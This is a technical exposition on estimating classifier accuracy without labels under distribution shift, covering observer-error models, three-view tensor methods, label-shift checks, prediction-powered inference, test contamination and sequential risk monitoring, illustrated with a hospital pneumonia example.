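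A fourth classifier that erred independently of the others would expose the problem, because six agreement rates would then have to fit four accuracies. But extra classifiers don't help if they all detect the wrong thing. Suppose the three classifiers actually detect chest infections of any kind, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and a quarter of the patients have an infection other than pneumonia. If the classifiers' errors are independent given infection, the agreement rates are still 74%, 66% and 62%. But the X-ray classifier's accuracy on *pneumonia* is $0.75\times90\%+0.25\times10\%=70\%$, and the others' are 65% and 60%. The method measures accuracy on whatever variable makes the classifiers independent, which may not be the label.

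*Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021) says that a Bayesian method by Platanios and co-authors needs only one mild assumption, that more than half of the classifiers have an error rate below 50%. This assumption would rule out the mirror solution, but it cannot be enough to determine accuracy. All three classifiers in the infection example satisfy it, and their agreement rates still give an accuracy estimate of 90% for a classifier that is 70% accurate.

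### From patient records to classifiers

The method began in medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling a patient's record when the true answer is unavailable. Their model gives every observer a confusion matrix, so error rates can differ between classes. The EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm starts from a guess. It then repeatedly uses the current error rates and class shares to compute, for each patient, the probability that each possible answer is the true one, and re-estimates both as if those probabilities were fractional labels. Dawid and Skene call this a slow but sure way to maximize the likelihood. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the same procedure for machine classifiers.

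Three observers can be enough because they provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Their yes-or-no answers form eight patterns whose frequencies sum to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the class prior and each observer's detection rate and false-positive rate. Two observers provide only three numbers for five unknowns, which is too few to determine them all.

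Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out that the pairwise covariances of the answers and their three-way central moment together determine the prior, up to swapping the classes. If $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of answers $i$ and $j$, $T$ the three-way moment and $\pi$ the share of positives, independence implies

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}}=\frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

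If the ratio is 2.25, for example, $\pi$ is 20% or 80%. The error rates then follow from the averages and covariances. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) likewise reduces the binary problem to estimating the class imbalance.

Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, posed the general problem of estimating a model's risk from unlabeled data. One of their examples has several hospitals that each release a classifier but keep their training records private. They assume that the class prior is known, as it often is for a disease. If a classifier is equally accurate on both classes and the prior is not 50%, the prior and the flagged share determine its accuracy without any other classifier:

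$$a=\frac{q-(1-\pi)}{2\pi-1},$$

where $q$ is the flagged share. A known prior also rules out the mirror solution. If 20% of patients are sick, a classifier with 90% accuracy flags 26% of them, and one with 10% accuracy flags 74%.

However, Donmez and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead when error rates differ between classes. The classifier from the label-shift example detects 80% of pneumonia cases and flags 5% of healthy patients. At a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 20% of all patients, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100%, although the classifier's error is 8%. Donmez and colleagues show that when error rates differ, one unlabeled population is not enough to determine a single classifier's risk, even with a known prior. Two populations with different known priors are enough, and Lu and colleagues later used this setting for training.

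With several classifiers, Donmez and colleagues maximize the joint likelihood. They prove that the estimates converge to the true error rates if the classifiers are conditionally independent, each is equally accurate on every class and better than chance, and the known prior is not uniform. To allow for dependence, they add an interaction between each pair of classifiers. For three binary classifiers, this model has 12 free parameters, but the predictions supply only seven numbers. The model therefore needs more classifiers or further restrictions. They find that the independence model is often accurate enough on real data.

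Their sequel, *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010), covers the continuous losses used in training, such as the logistic loss. It assumes that a linear classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed within each class, so the hospital can fit two bell curves to the unlabeled scores and compute the risk from them. The hospital again needs to know the class prior. In an experiment on news articles with 30% positives, slightly wrong priors did little harm, but very wrong ones made the method useless.

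### Three views and an additive loss

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, handle continuous losses without assuming bell curves or a known prior. Their three-view assumption has two parts. First, the input splits into three parts, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, that are independent given the label in the target. Each part, or view, can be as large as a whole X-ray. Second, the loss splits along the same lines:

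$$\ell(x,y)=A(x)-\sum_{v=1}^3 f_v(x_v,y).$$

Here $f_v(x_v,y)$ is the score that the model gives to class $y$ from view $v$, and $A(x)$ does not depend on the label. Suppose the model adds its three scores for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. Its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class, then has this form with

$$A(x)=\ln\sum_{y'}\exp\Big(\sum_{v=1}^3 f_v(x_v,y')\Big).$$

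Each view can have its own neural network, but the model may combine the views only by adding their scores. A network that mixes the X-ray and the blood test in its hidden layers does not generally qualify. With more than three independent views, the user can group them into three.

The unknown part of the risk is how the scores behave in each class. For each view, the conditional risk matrix $M_v$ records this:

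$$(M_v)_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_T[\,f_v(x_v,i)\mid y=j\,].$$

Entry $(i,j)$ is the average score for class $i$ among target patients whose true class is $j$. If the scores were hard predictions of 0 or 1, this would be an ordinary confusion matrix. With $k$ classes and class priors $\pi_j$, the target risk is

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}_T[A(x)]-\sum_{j=1}^k\pi_j\sum_{v=1}^3(M_v)_{jj}.$$

The hospital can average $A(x)$ over unlabeled inputs, so it only needs to find the matrices and the priors.

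### Solving for the risk matrices

Let $h_v$ be the list of the $k$ scores from view $v$, and $m_{v,j}$ the $j$-th column of $M_v$, which is the average of $h_v$ in class $j$. Conditional independence means that within a class, the average of a product of scores from different views is the product of their averages. Summing over the classes gives the moment equations:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[h_v]=\sum_j\pi_j\,m_{v,j},\qquad \mathbb{E}_T[h_v\otimes h_{v'}]=\sum_j\pi_j\,m_{v,j}\otimes m_{v',j}\quad(v\ne v'),$$

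$$\mathbb{E}_T[h_1\otimes h_2\otimes h_3]=\sum_j\pi_j\,m_{1,j}\otimes m_{2,j}\otimes m_{3,j}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the table of all products of entries, one from each vector. With ten classes, the last equation describes a $10\times10\times10$ table of averages. The left-hand sides involve only scores, so the hospital can estimate them by running the model on unlabeled patients. This approach, the method of moments, uses only the averages that the assumption constrains and leaves the rest of the scores' distribution unspecified.

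Tensor decomposition solves the equations by writing the three-way table as a sum of $k$ tables, one per class, each the product of three columns. If every $M_v$ has full rank, this decomposition is unique except for the order of the classes. A two-way table generally has many such decompositions, just as an agreement rate of 74% is consistent with many pairs of accuracies.

The full-rank condition fails when a binary model's two scores are always opposite in sign and equal in size, because the rows of $M_v$ are then proportional. If the average score differs between the classes, adding the same nonzero constant to both scores restores full rank without changing the predictions or the loss.

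In the final step, Steinhardt and Liang match the recovered columns to class names by choosing the matching with the lowest estimated risk. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 matchings, but a standard assignment algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to $k^3$, where $k$ is the number of classes. This gives an estimate of what they call the optimistic risk, the lowest risk under any relabeling of the classes. The optimistic risk can be lower than the true risk, but the two are equal if, within each class, the model's average loss is lowest for the correct label.

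Suppose three digit classifiers make no mistakes on eight of the ten digits, but after a shift each labels 80% of fours as nines and 80% of nines as fours. If the digits are equally common, each classifier's error is 16%. The matching step swaps the two names, so the estimated error is 4%. Unlabeled data alone cannot correct this, because the data would look the same if people had swapped the meanings of "four" and "nine."

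### How many unlabeled inputs it takes

Steinhardt and Liang prove that, for a fixed model and any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the method recovers the risk matrices and priors to within $\epsilon$, up to the order of the classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of unlabeled inputs is

$$m=\text{poly}\!\left(k,\frac1{\pi_{\min}},\frac1{\sigma_{\min}},\tau\right)\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

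"Poly" stands for a polynomial that they do not write out. Its arguments and the last factor have the following meanings:

- $k$ is the number of classes.
- $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class. If only one patient in a thousand has a disease, the hospital needs many patients before the averages say much about that class.
- $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the three matrices $M_v$. It is close to zero when two classes get nearly the same average scores, and the classes are then hard to separate. If the views tell us nothing about the label, it is exactly zero and no amount of data is enough.
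- $\tau$ measures the size of the scores, and so how much the loss can vary.
- The factor $\ln(2/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ is the usual price of precision, as in Hoeffding's inequality.

The guarantee does not include the number of pixels, the number of model parameters, or any distance between source and target. It also does not require the model to contain the true relation between inputs and labels.

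The theorem is nevertheless no use as a numerical guarantee, because the result it builds on has an unspecified constant and the required sample size grows with the tenth power of $k$. Steinhardt and Liang say the dependence on $k$ is roughly cubic in practice.

The estimate also has some bias. The sample averages on the left of the moment equations are unbiased, but solving the equations involves products, roots and division, which introduce bias, as they do for estimated weights. Choosing the lowest-risk matching also tends to lower the estimate. The estimate is still consistent: it converges to the optimistic risk as the sample grows. The theorem bounds its total error, including the bias, and the earlier decomposition of excess risk showed that such a bound is enough for a guarantee if it covers every candidate model.

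The method still works when the views are dependent given the label, if they are independent given a finer classification and the scores can be extended so that the matrices for the finer classes have full rank. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, so parts of the same image are dependent even when we know that it shows a 4, but they may be independent once we also know the style of 4. The method also applies to sequences, such as tagging each word in a sentence, if the labels and inputs follow a hidden Markov model. The past, present and future then serve as three views of the current label.

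### Learning from a seed model

If the hospital can estimate risk, it can try to train a model by minimizing the estimate. It can't tell from unlabeled data alone which class is which, so Steinhardt and Liang assume access to a seed model whose optimistic risk equals its true risk. The first hospital's classifier could be the seed model, even if it is inaccurate, as long as permuting its class labels would not lower its risk.

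For logistic regression each score is linear in the parameter vector $\theta$, and the risk becomes

$$R_T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_T[A(\theta;x)]-\theta\cdot\bar\phi,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average over target patients of the features that go with their true labels. Only $\bar\phi$ depends on labels. The same decomposition, with the features added to the scores, gives an estimate $\hat\phi$. Training then minimizes the risk with $\hat\phi$ in place of $\bar\phi$, over parameter vectors of length at most $\rho$. This is a convex problem.

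If $\hat\phi$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\bar\phi$, the estimated risk of every allowed model is within $\epsilon\rho$ of its true risk, because $|\theta\cdot(\hat\phi-\bar\phi)|\le\rho\,\epsilon$. The argument that gave the bound $2D$ then gives

$$R_T(\hat\theta)\le\min_{\|\theta\|\le\rho}R_T(\theta)+2\epsilon\rho.$$

With $\rho=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the excess log loss is at most 0.2. This bound ignores the sampling error in the average of $A$, which Steinhardt and Liang describe as generally of lower order. Estimating $\bar\phi$ typically takes about $d$ times as many inputs as estimating one model's risk, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With labels, learning also takes about $d$ times as many examples as evaluation.

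The seed model's risk must also be clearly lower under the correct naming of the classes than under the next best one. The theorem for learning requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than this gap.

### Experiments on recombined digits

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, which they altered so that the three-view assumption held. To make each image, they picked a digit, chose three pictures of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. Three sets of pixels from a single picture would not be independent, because the same pen and slant affect them all. They created the shift by changing each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the center, with a distortion level from 0 to 10. This alters each pixel separately, so the views stay independent.

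They trained a model on 10,000 undistorted images and estimated its risk at each level of distortion from 10,000 unlabeled test images. For comparison, they used the error on held-out source images, which is valid only without a shift, and the average uncertainty of the model's own predictions, which is valid only if those predictions are calibrated. The tensor method estimated the risk accurately across the range of distortion, and was slightly more accurate when a second optimization step refined its solution.

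At low distortion, the model adapted by training on the estimated risk did worse than the unadapted seed model. Steinhardt and Liang suggest that this was probably because of sampling error. At higher distortion, the adapted model was far more robust and performed nearly as well as a model trained with labels from the test distribution. A hospital would therefore want to know whether the shift is large before adapting its model.

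They also trained a seed model on only 300 labeled images. Adaptation still generally worked, but the results varied more, and sometimes the decomposition started from a bad solution and they had to train a different seed model. These experiments support the mathematics and show that moderate sample sizes can be enough, but the views were independent in all of them.

### A contract for machine learning systems

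A software contract states what a program will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou called for learning systems with similar contracts. Steinhardt and Liang describe the usual contract for these systems as weak. It guarantees that the test error will be close to the training error if the training and test distributions are similar. Their theorem instead guarantees that the test error will be close to the estimate if the three-view assumption holds. The model may still perform badly, but the user will know this from the estimate.

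*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that Steinhardt co-wrote, discusses this work under robustness to distributional change. One risk it describes is that a system can be confident but wrong on new inputs, so that nobody checks its answers. It also describes covariate shift as a strong and untestable assumption that could lead to silent failures. Estimating risk is in one respect easier than adapting to the target, because when a model cannot predict well, the estimator only has to return a large number.

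The agenda treats the three-view method as an example of partial specification, in which the user makes assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and leaves the rest unspecified. A contract then requires source and target to match only in those aspects. The agenda leaves open whether such models can scale to complex modern applications or will remain limited to simple situations and cautious predictions. Its proposed test is a speech recognizer that stays well calibrated on noisy and accented speech.

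### Fewer views, dependent views and unreliable annotators

Steinhardt and Liang consider the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They leave open whether one can still estimate the risk when the views are somewhat dependent, and whether two independent views give an upper bound on it. Two independent views do give a bound in the simplest binary case. If the X-ray and blood classifiers agree on 74% of patients, and each is better than chance and equally accurate on both classes, then neither can be less than 74% accurate, because the other would have to be more than 100% accurate.

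Two views can be enough to recover each class's distribution if there are several unlabeled populations. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, study populations that mix the same classes in different, unknown proportions. Suppose 60% of a lung clinic's patients and 20% of the second hospital's have pneumonia, and that X-ray and blood results are independent within each class. In both populations the results are correlated, because sick patients tend to have abnormal values on both tests. Subtracting half of the hospital's distribution from the clinic's removes the healthy patients, so the correlation disappears. The method searches for combinations of the populations in which the two measurements are independent.

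With two classes, the main condition is that each measurement is distributed differently in sick and healthy patients. Mixture-proportion estimation, by contrast, needs irreducibility, which Kanamori and colleagues note is generally untestable from unlabeled mixtures. Independence in a candidate combination can be checked on held-out data. Kanamori and colleagues also prove that the method remains stable when independence holds only approximately, which partly addresses the question about dependent views. They tested the method on simulated data and on measurements of blood cells.

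Hanada and Futami use unreliable human labelers in place of views of the input. Suppose two doctors read every image in a hospital's archive, and the hospital splits the images into those with low and high scores from a classifier. The hospital observes how often each doctor reports pneumonia and how often both do.

| Share of images reported as pneumonia | Low-score group | High-score group |
|---|---|---|
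| Doctor A | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Doctor B | 16% | 40% |
| Both | 6.05% | 28.25% |

These six numbers determine six unknowns. Solving for them shows that pneumonia is present in 10% of the low group and 50% of the high group. Doctor A detects 80% of cases with a 5% false positive rate, and doctor B detects 70% with a 10% false positive rate. The solution is unique if the groups have different shares of pneumonia, each doctor reports it more often in sick patients than in healthy ones, and, among patients with the same true label, the doctors' errors are independent of each other and of the score. With three or more doctors, the hospital does not need the groups.

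Once the error rates are known, the hospital can correct each label. A report from doctor A counts as $(1-0.05)/0.75\approx1.27$ if positive and $-0.05/0.75\approx-0.07$ if negative. These values average 1 over sick patients and 0 over healthy ones, so substituting them for the true labels gives an unbiased estimate of any loss that is linear in the label. With two classes, every loss is linear in the label. Using estimated error rates introduces some bias, which Hanada and Futami include in their bounds.

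Hanada and Futami aim to measure and improve a classifier's calibration. On census data with simulated annotators, the average calibration error was 6.6 percentage points before adjustment. Adjusting the predictions to the averaged noisy labels raised it to 9.2 points, and adjusting them to corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. The simulated annotators were designed to make independent errors, so Hanada and Futami also used human labels for small photographs, where a confusing picture may mislead several people at once. The corrected estimates stayed close to those from the original reference labels and moved in the same direction after each adjustment, while estimates from averaged human labels moved in the wrong direction. This suggests that the method can tolerate some dependence between annotators' errors, but the evidence comes from one data set and an easy task, telling animals from vehicles.

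## Checking the estimate before and after deployment

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption that the hospital accepts based on what it knows about its patients. Most also depend on weights, error rates or class shares that the hospital had to estimate. The two hospitals can detect some failures with data they already have, but the second hospital needs diagnoses for some of its own patients to detect the others.

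### Checks that need no target labels

The first check is for overlap, because weighting can't make up for patients missing from the source. The hospital can look at the archive images that the domain classifier, already trained to estimate the weights, confidently assigns to the second hospital. Suppose these images form a recognizable group that makes up 10% of the archive, and none of 10,000 source images belongs to it. If the group's share of the source were above 0.03%, the chance of finding no member among 10,000 images would be below 5%. The group's weight is therefore probably above $0.10/0.0003$, or about 330. Whether the group is absent from the source or just extremely rare, the labeled data contain no examples of it. The hospital can still estimate the error on the other 90% of patients and assume that the group's error could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the estimate for the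 others is 8%, the overall error lies between 7.2% and 17.2%, apart from sampling error.

The hospital should define the group on one half of the images and count its members in the other half, because a flexible classifier can always find a cluster of target images that happens to contain no source images.

If the supports overlap, the next thing to look at is the largest weights. In the portable-scanner example, 10,000 source patients include about ten with a portable image, and each of these has a weight of 500. Each therefore carries about 5% of the total weight, and changing one diagnosis can move the estimated error by five points. The effective sample size summarizes this problem in one number, but it looks healthy if the sample happens to contain no heavily weighted patients at all. An identity helps here:

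$$\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]=\mathbb{E}_T[w(x)].$$

The hospital can estimate the left side from the labeled sample and the right side from the archive. With 100 source patients, none of whom has a portable image, the estimates are 0.25 for the left side and about 250 for the right. This gap shows that the labeled sample is missing the patients who matter most to the estimate.

For label shift, the corresponding check is on the confusion matrix. With two classes, the hospital divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so it needs to know how uncertain that difference is. Suppose the poor classifier's rates, 30% of the sick flagged and 20% of the healthy, come from 100 sick and 1,000 healthy patients. The difference is 10 points with a standard error of 4.8, so the 95% confidence interval for the divisor runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, which is too wide to give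 a sensible estimate of the class priors.

An impossible prior, such as a negative one, can be evidence against the label shift assumption itself. The usual classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If it flags only 3% of the archive, the inferred share of pneumonia is $(0.03-0.05)/0.75\approx-2.7\%$. With 10,000 archive images and 9,000 healthy source patients, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the negative value. Small batches, however, often give negative estimates even when label shift holds.

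Finally, the hospital can split the data in half and repeat the whole calculation, including fitting the weights, on each half. The difference between the two estimates should have a standard deviation of about twice the standard error of the full estimate. In the example with inpatients and outpatients, that is 5.4 points for 1,000 records, so a gap of 15 points would be suspicious. Splitting by date or ward is more informative than splitting at random, because it also tests whether the source is a single distribution. However, agreement between the halves is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the portable-scanner example, 90% of samples of 100 patients contain no portable image, in which case both halves give an estimate of zero.

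### What unlabeled data can refute

Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes. This restricts every feature of the images, and estimating the prior from the share of flagged images uses only one of these restrictions. The test for impossible priors did not catch the error in the new-scanner example, where the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 10% and the hospital inferred a prior of 8.5% instead of 2%. Suppose the hospital now sorts the classifier's scores into three ranges, where the high range contains the flagged images.

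| Score | Healthy, source | Sick, source | Expected in target with 8.5% sick | Observed in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Middle | 15% | 10% | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| High | 5% | 80% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The prior that fits the high scores predicts far too few middle scores. No other prior fixes this, because every mixture of the two classes has between 10% and 15% of its scores in the middle range. The observed share is 19.8%, with a standard error of 0.4 points for 10,000 images, so the hospital can reject label shift. A second classifier would provide a similar test. If the scanner doesn't affect a blood test, a classifier that uses the blood test will give an estimated prior near 2%, which contradicts the first classifier's estimate.

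But suppose the scanner instead changes the images so that 6.7% of healthy patients now have images exactly like those of pneumonia patients. The false-positive rate again rises to 10%. The archive is a perfect mixture of the source classes, with an apparent prior of $0.02+0.98\times0.067\approx8.5\%$. No test on the images can reject label shift here, whatever features the hospital uses and however many images it has. Passing the mixture test is therefore much weaker evidence than failing it.

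Unlabeled target images can't disprove covariate shift with overlapping support, because any set of them is consistent with diagnoses drawn from $p_S(y\mid x)$. If a test without target diagnoses wrongly rejects covariate shift at most 5% of the time, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the assumption is badly wrong, because the unlabeled data have the same distribution whether or not the true diagnoses follow $p_S(y\mid x)$. Comparing inputs from two hospitals can show that the inputs have changed, but covariate shift allows for that.

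The other assumptions fall between these two. As earlier examples showed, unlabeled data can only sometimes refute an assumed mixture proportion or the assumption that several classifiers are independent.

### Predicting accuracy without naming the shift

Some methods skip the identifying assumption and predict accuracy from the model's behavior on the new inputs. Garg and colleagues proposed a practical one, average thresholded confidence, alongside their impossibility result. It finds the confidence threshold $t$ for which the share of source images below $t$ equals the source error. The predicted target error is the share of target images below $t$. For example, if the source error is 8% and the model's confidence is below 0.7 on 8% of source images, then a target with 15% of images below 0.7 has a predicted error of 15%.

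The images below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, because the threshold is chosen only so that their number matches the number of errors on the source data. The method can therefore fail even under an exact covariate shift. For example, the earlier classifier, which is wrong on 5% of outpatients and 30% of inpatients, would be well calibrated if its confidence were close to 95% for outpatients and 70% for inpatients. Inpatients make up 10% of the source, where the error is 7.5%, so three quarters of the inpatients would then fall below the threshold. At the second hospital, where half the patients are inpatients, the method would estimate an error of 37.5%, but the true error is 17.5%. Averaging the model's predicted probability of error over all patients there would have given the right answer.

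But that simpler average requires the model to be calibrated on the target distribution, and Garg and colleagues point out that deep networks calibrated on a source distribution are rarely calibrated on a new one. Their threshold also has no guarantee for any particular shift.

Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 paper on disagreement discrepancy bounds the target error instead of predicting it. If each image has one correct label, the error of $f$ is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labeling $y^*$. Writing $\text{dis}_D(f,h)$ for the rate at which $f$ and $h$ disagree under distribution $D$, we have

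$$R_T(f)=R_S(f)+\big[\text{dis}_T(f,y^*)-\text{dis}_S(f,y^*)\big].$$

The term in brackets depends on the true labels, which are unknown. The method replaces them with the predictions of a "critic," a second model trained to agree with $f$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Training the critic requires no target labels. If the best critic disagrees with $f$ on 3% of source images and 15% of target images, and the source error is 8%, the bound is $8\% + (15\% - 3\%) = 20\%$, plus a margin for sampling error.

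The bound also assumes that the true labeling doesn't produce a larger increase in disagreement than the critic does. This assumption can fail if the class of critics is too simple to represent what has changed, or if training doesn't find the best critic. If the class is too rich, the assumption is safe, but some critic agrees with $f$ on every source image and disagrees on every target image, which makes the bound 108% and therefore useless.

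Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, note that bounds of this kind need the training data at deployment. They also object that these bounds are sensitive to harmless shifts. A critic can exploit any difference between the hospitals' images, even one that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. The monitoring experiments described below don't show how the thresholding and disagreement methods compare, because neither is among the baselines and the experiments measure alarms, not predicted error rates.

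### Adding a few target labels

If the second hospital has diagnoses for some of its own patients, it no longer needs an assumption that links it to the first. The simplest estimate of the risk is the classifier's average loss on those patients. This average is imprecise when there are few labels, but the archive can make it more precise.

Suppose a second, larger model also reads the X-rays. Write $\tilde y(x)$ for its answer, which serves as a machine label. For any such labels, good or bad,

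$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(f(x),\tilde y)]+\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(f(x),y)-\ell(f(x),\tilde y)],$$

because the machine-labeled loss cancels. The first term needs no diagnoses, so the hospital can average it over $N$ archive images $x'_j$. The second term is the error that the machine labels introduce, and the hospital estimates it from $n$ diagnosed patients:

$$\hat R_{\text{PP}}(f)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\ell(f(x'_j),\tilde y'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\big].$$

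Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The estimate has the same form as the doubly robust one, but the labeled patients come from the target. The correction therefore needs no weights, and the estimate is unbiased regardless of how accurate the machine labels are.

Suppose the classifier disagrees with the machine labels on 10% of 10,000 archive images. Doctors then diagnose 200 patients chosen at random. The classifier is wrong on 32 of these patients (16%) according to the doctors' diagnoses, and on 22 (11%) according to the machine labels. The difference comes from 12 mistakes that don't show up under the machine labels and 2 correct predictions that are counted as mistakes. The correction is therefore $(12-2)/200=5\%$, and the estimated error is $10\%+5\%=15\%$.

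The differences are $+1$ for 12 patients, $-1$ for 2 and zero for the rest, so their variance is $14/200-0.05^2=0.0675$. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0675}{200}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{10{,}000}}\approx1.9\text{ points}.$$

With the diagnoses alone, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.16\times0.84/200}\approx2.6$ percentage points, and the hospital would need about 390 diagnoses instead of 200 to match the precision of the combined estimate. Nearly all the error left in the combined estimate comes from the 200 patients, so enlarging the archive would hardly help.

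Poor machine labels can make the estimate worse. If the larger model tossed a coin for every patient, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 4.4 points. The remedy is to multiply both machine-labeled terms by a number $\eta$. They still cancel on average, and the variance is lowest at

$$\eta^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,\tilde u)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde u)},$$

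where $u$ is a patient's true loss and $\tilde u$ the machine-labeled one. For coin tosses the covariance is zero, so $\eta^*=0$ and only the diagnoses count. In the example $\eta^*$ is about 0.83, which changes the estimate to 15.2% and lowers its standard error slightly, to 1.8 points. Choosing $\eta$ from the same 200 patients introduces a small bias, which the hospital can avoid by choosing it from earlier data.

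The deployed classifier can supply its own machine labels if the loss takes its confidence into account, but not if the loss is the error rate, because its predictions would always match those labels.

The 200 patients must be a random sample of the target. Otherwise the hospital has to reweight them by their chance of being tested, as it would for selectively tested source patients.

The hospital can also use a few labels to test covariate shift, or any other assumption. If the assumption-based estimate was 8%, it is more than three standard errors below 15%, so the assumption or the weights are wrong. Detecting a smaller discrepancy takes more labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point error at 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 420 diagnoses alone, or 220 if it also uses the machine labels.

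### Why the labels have to be fresh

These calculations require that nobody used the 200 patients to train or adapt the classifier. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what happens when this condition fails. The work is motivated by large models that may have trained on the benchmarks used to test them. It assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so its results concern contaminated test data and not distribution shift.

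Estimating the true risk to within $\alpha$ takes the usual number of fresh labeled examples, on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\alpha^2$. If the model's developer may have seen all the labeled examples, and the evaluator sees only the model's answers on them, evaluation is possible only when a small number of distinct inputs account for most cases. Suppose two models answer every test example correctly, but one is right on all other inputs and the other is wrong on all of them. The evaluator receives identical data from both. Talwar proves that if $k$ examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within 5 percentage points on average, then some set of $k$ inputs must cover at least 90% of the distribution. A transit company's chatbot might meet this condition because many customers ask the same questions, but chest X-rays don't because no two images are identical.

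Even when the condition holds, the cost is high. Suppose $k$ inputs cover all but a share $\gamma$ of cases. For an error rate with $K$ classes, Talwar shows that

$$\frac{k\ln(k/\delta)}{\alpha}+\frac{2\,(k\ln K+\ln(2/\delta))}{\alpha^2}$$

examples are enough to estimate the error to within $3\alpha+\gamma$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For 1,000 common inputs, two classes and $\alpha=\delta=0.05$, that is about 760,000 examples for an accuracy of 15 points plus $\gamma$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the 15 points with 67 fresh ones.

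Talwar then lets the evaluator query the model on fresh unlabeled inputs. This helps only if the true labeling belongs to a known, limited class and there are enough labeled examples to identify it. Suppose each input has 64 yes-or-no features, and the label depends on whether the number of "yes" answers in some unknown subset of the features is odd or even. With 63 or fewer labeled examples, at least two subsets fit all the labels, and they disagree on half of all inputs. A model that follows one of them is either perfect or wrong half the time, and the evaluator can't tell which, even with unlimited unlabeled inputs. For some other classes the remaining uncertainty may be small, since the theorem rules out only an error that shrinks to zero.

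With enough labels, the evaluator can sometimes use a self-corrector, which queries the model at several related inputs and combines the answers into a corrected prediction. These predictions form a function in the limited class. That function is too simple to have memorized the test data, so the evaluator can still measure its error with the old labels. The evaluator then uses fresh unlabeled inputs to estimate how often the model disagrees with it. For the odd-or-even class with $d$ features, labeled and unlabeled samples of order $d/\alpha^2$ are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Talwar gives no such procedure for inputs like chest X-rays, so the hospital still needs fresh diagnoses.

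### Checking repeatedly without too many false alarms

After deployment, the hospital will want to check the error repeatedly. If it runs an independent test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}\approx93\%$. Sequential monitoring instead limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one such method as a betting game. The hospital bets that the classifier's expected loss exceeds an acceptable level $\epsilon$. It starts with a wealth of 1, and after each patient's diagnosis becomes known, its wealth is

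$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^t\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the loss on patient $i$ and $\lambda_i$, between 0 and $1/\epsilon$, is the size of the bet. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$.

Let $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both be 10% and $\lambda$ be 2. Each mistake by the classifier multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is $0.1\times2.8+0.9\times0.8=1$, so the wealth stays constant on average. At lower error rates it shrinks on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta=10$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta=10\%$. This holds over any length of time and for any pattern of shifts, as long as the expected loss never exceeds $\epsilon$ and each bet depends only on earlier patients.

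If the error rate rises to 30%, a bet of 2 typically brings the wealth to 10 after about 15 patients. At 15%, the same bet is too large, and the wealth tends to shrink even though the error is above the limit. With a bet of 0.56, the wealth would reach 10 after about 190 patients. Timans and colleagues therefore set each bet from the mean and variance of past losses. They warn that detection slows when the shift comes late, because the wealth must first regain what it lost before the shift. A sliding window that drops old observations speeds up detection but increases the chance of a false alarm.

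Their experiments monitored outlier detection as unfamiliar images gradually replaced familiar ones in a stream, and prediction sets for satellite photographs from successive years. Raising an alarm whenever the plain running average exceeded the limit caused many false alarms. The betting method took longer to raise an alarm but kept false alarms under control, and it tracked the true risk most closely among the methods that guarantee this control. It needs the true label after every prediction, which a hospital will rarely have.

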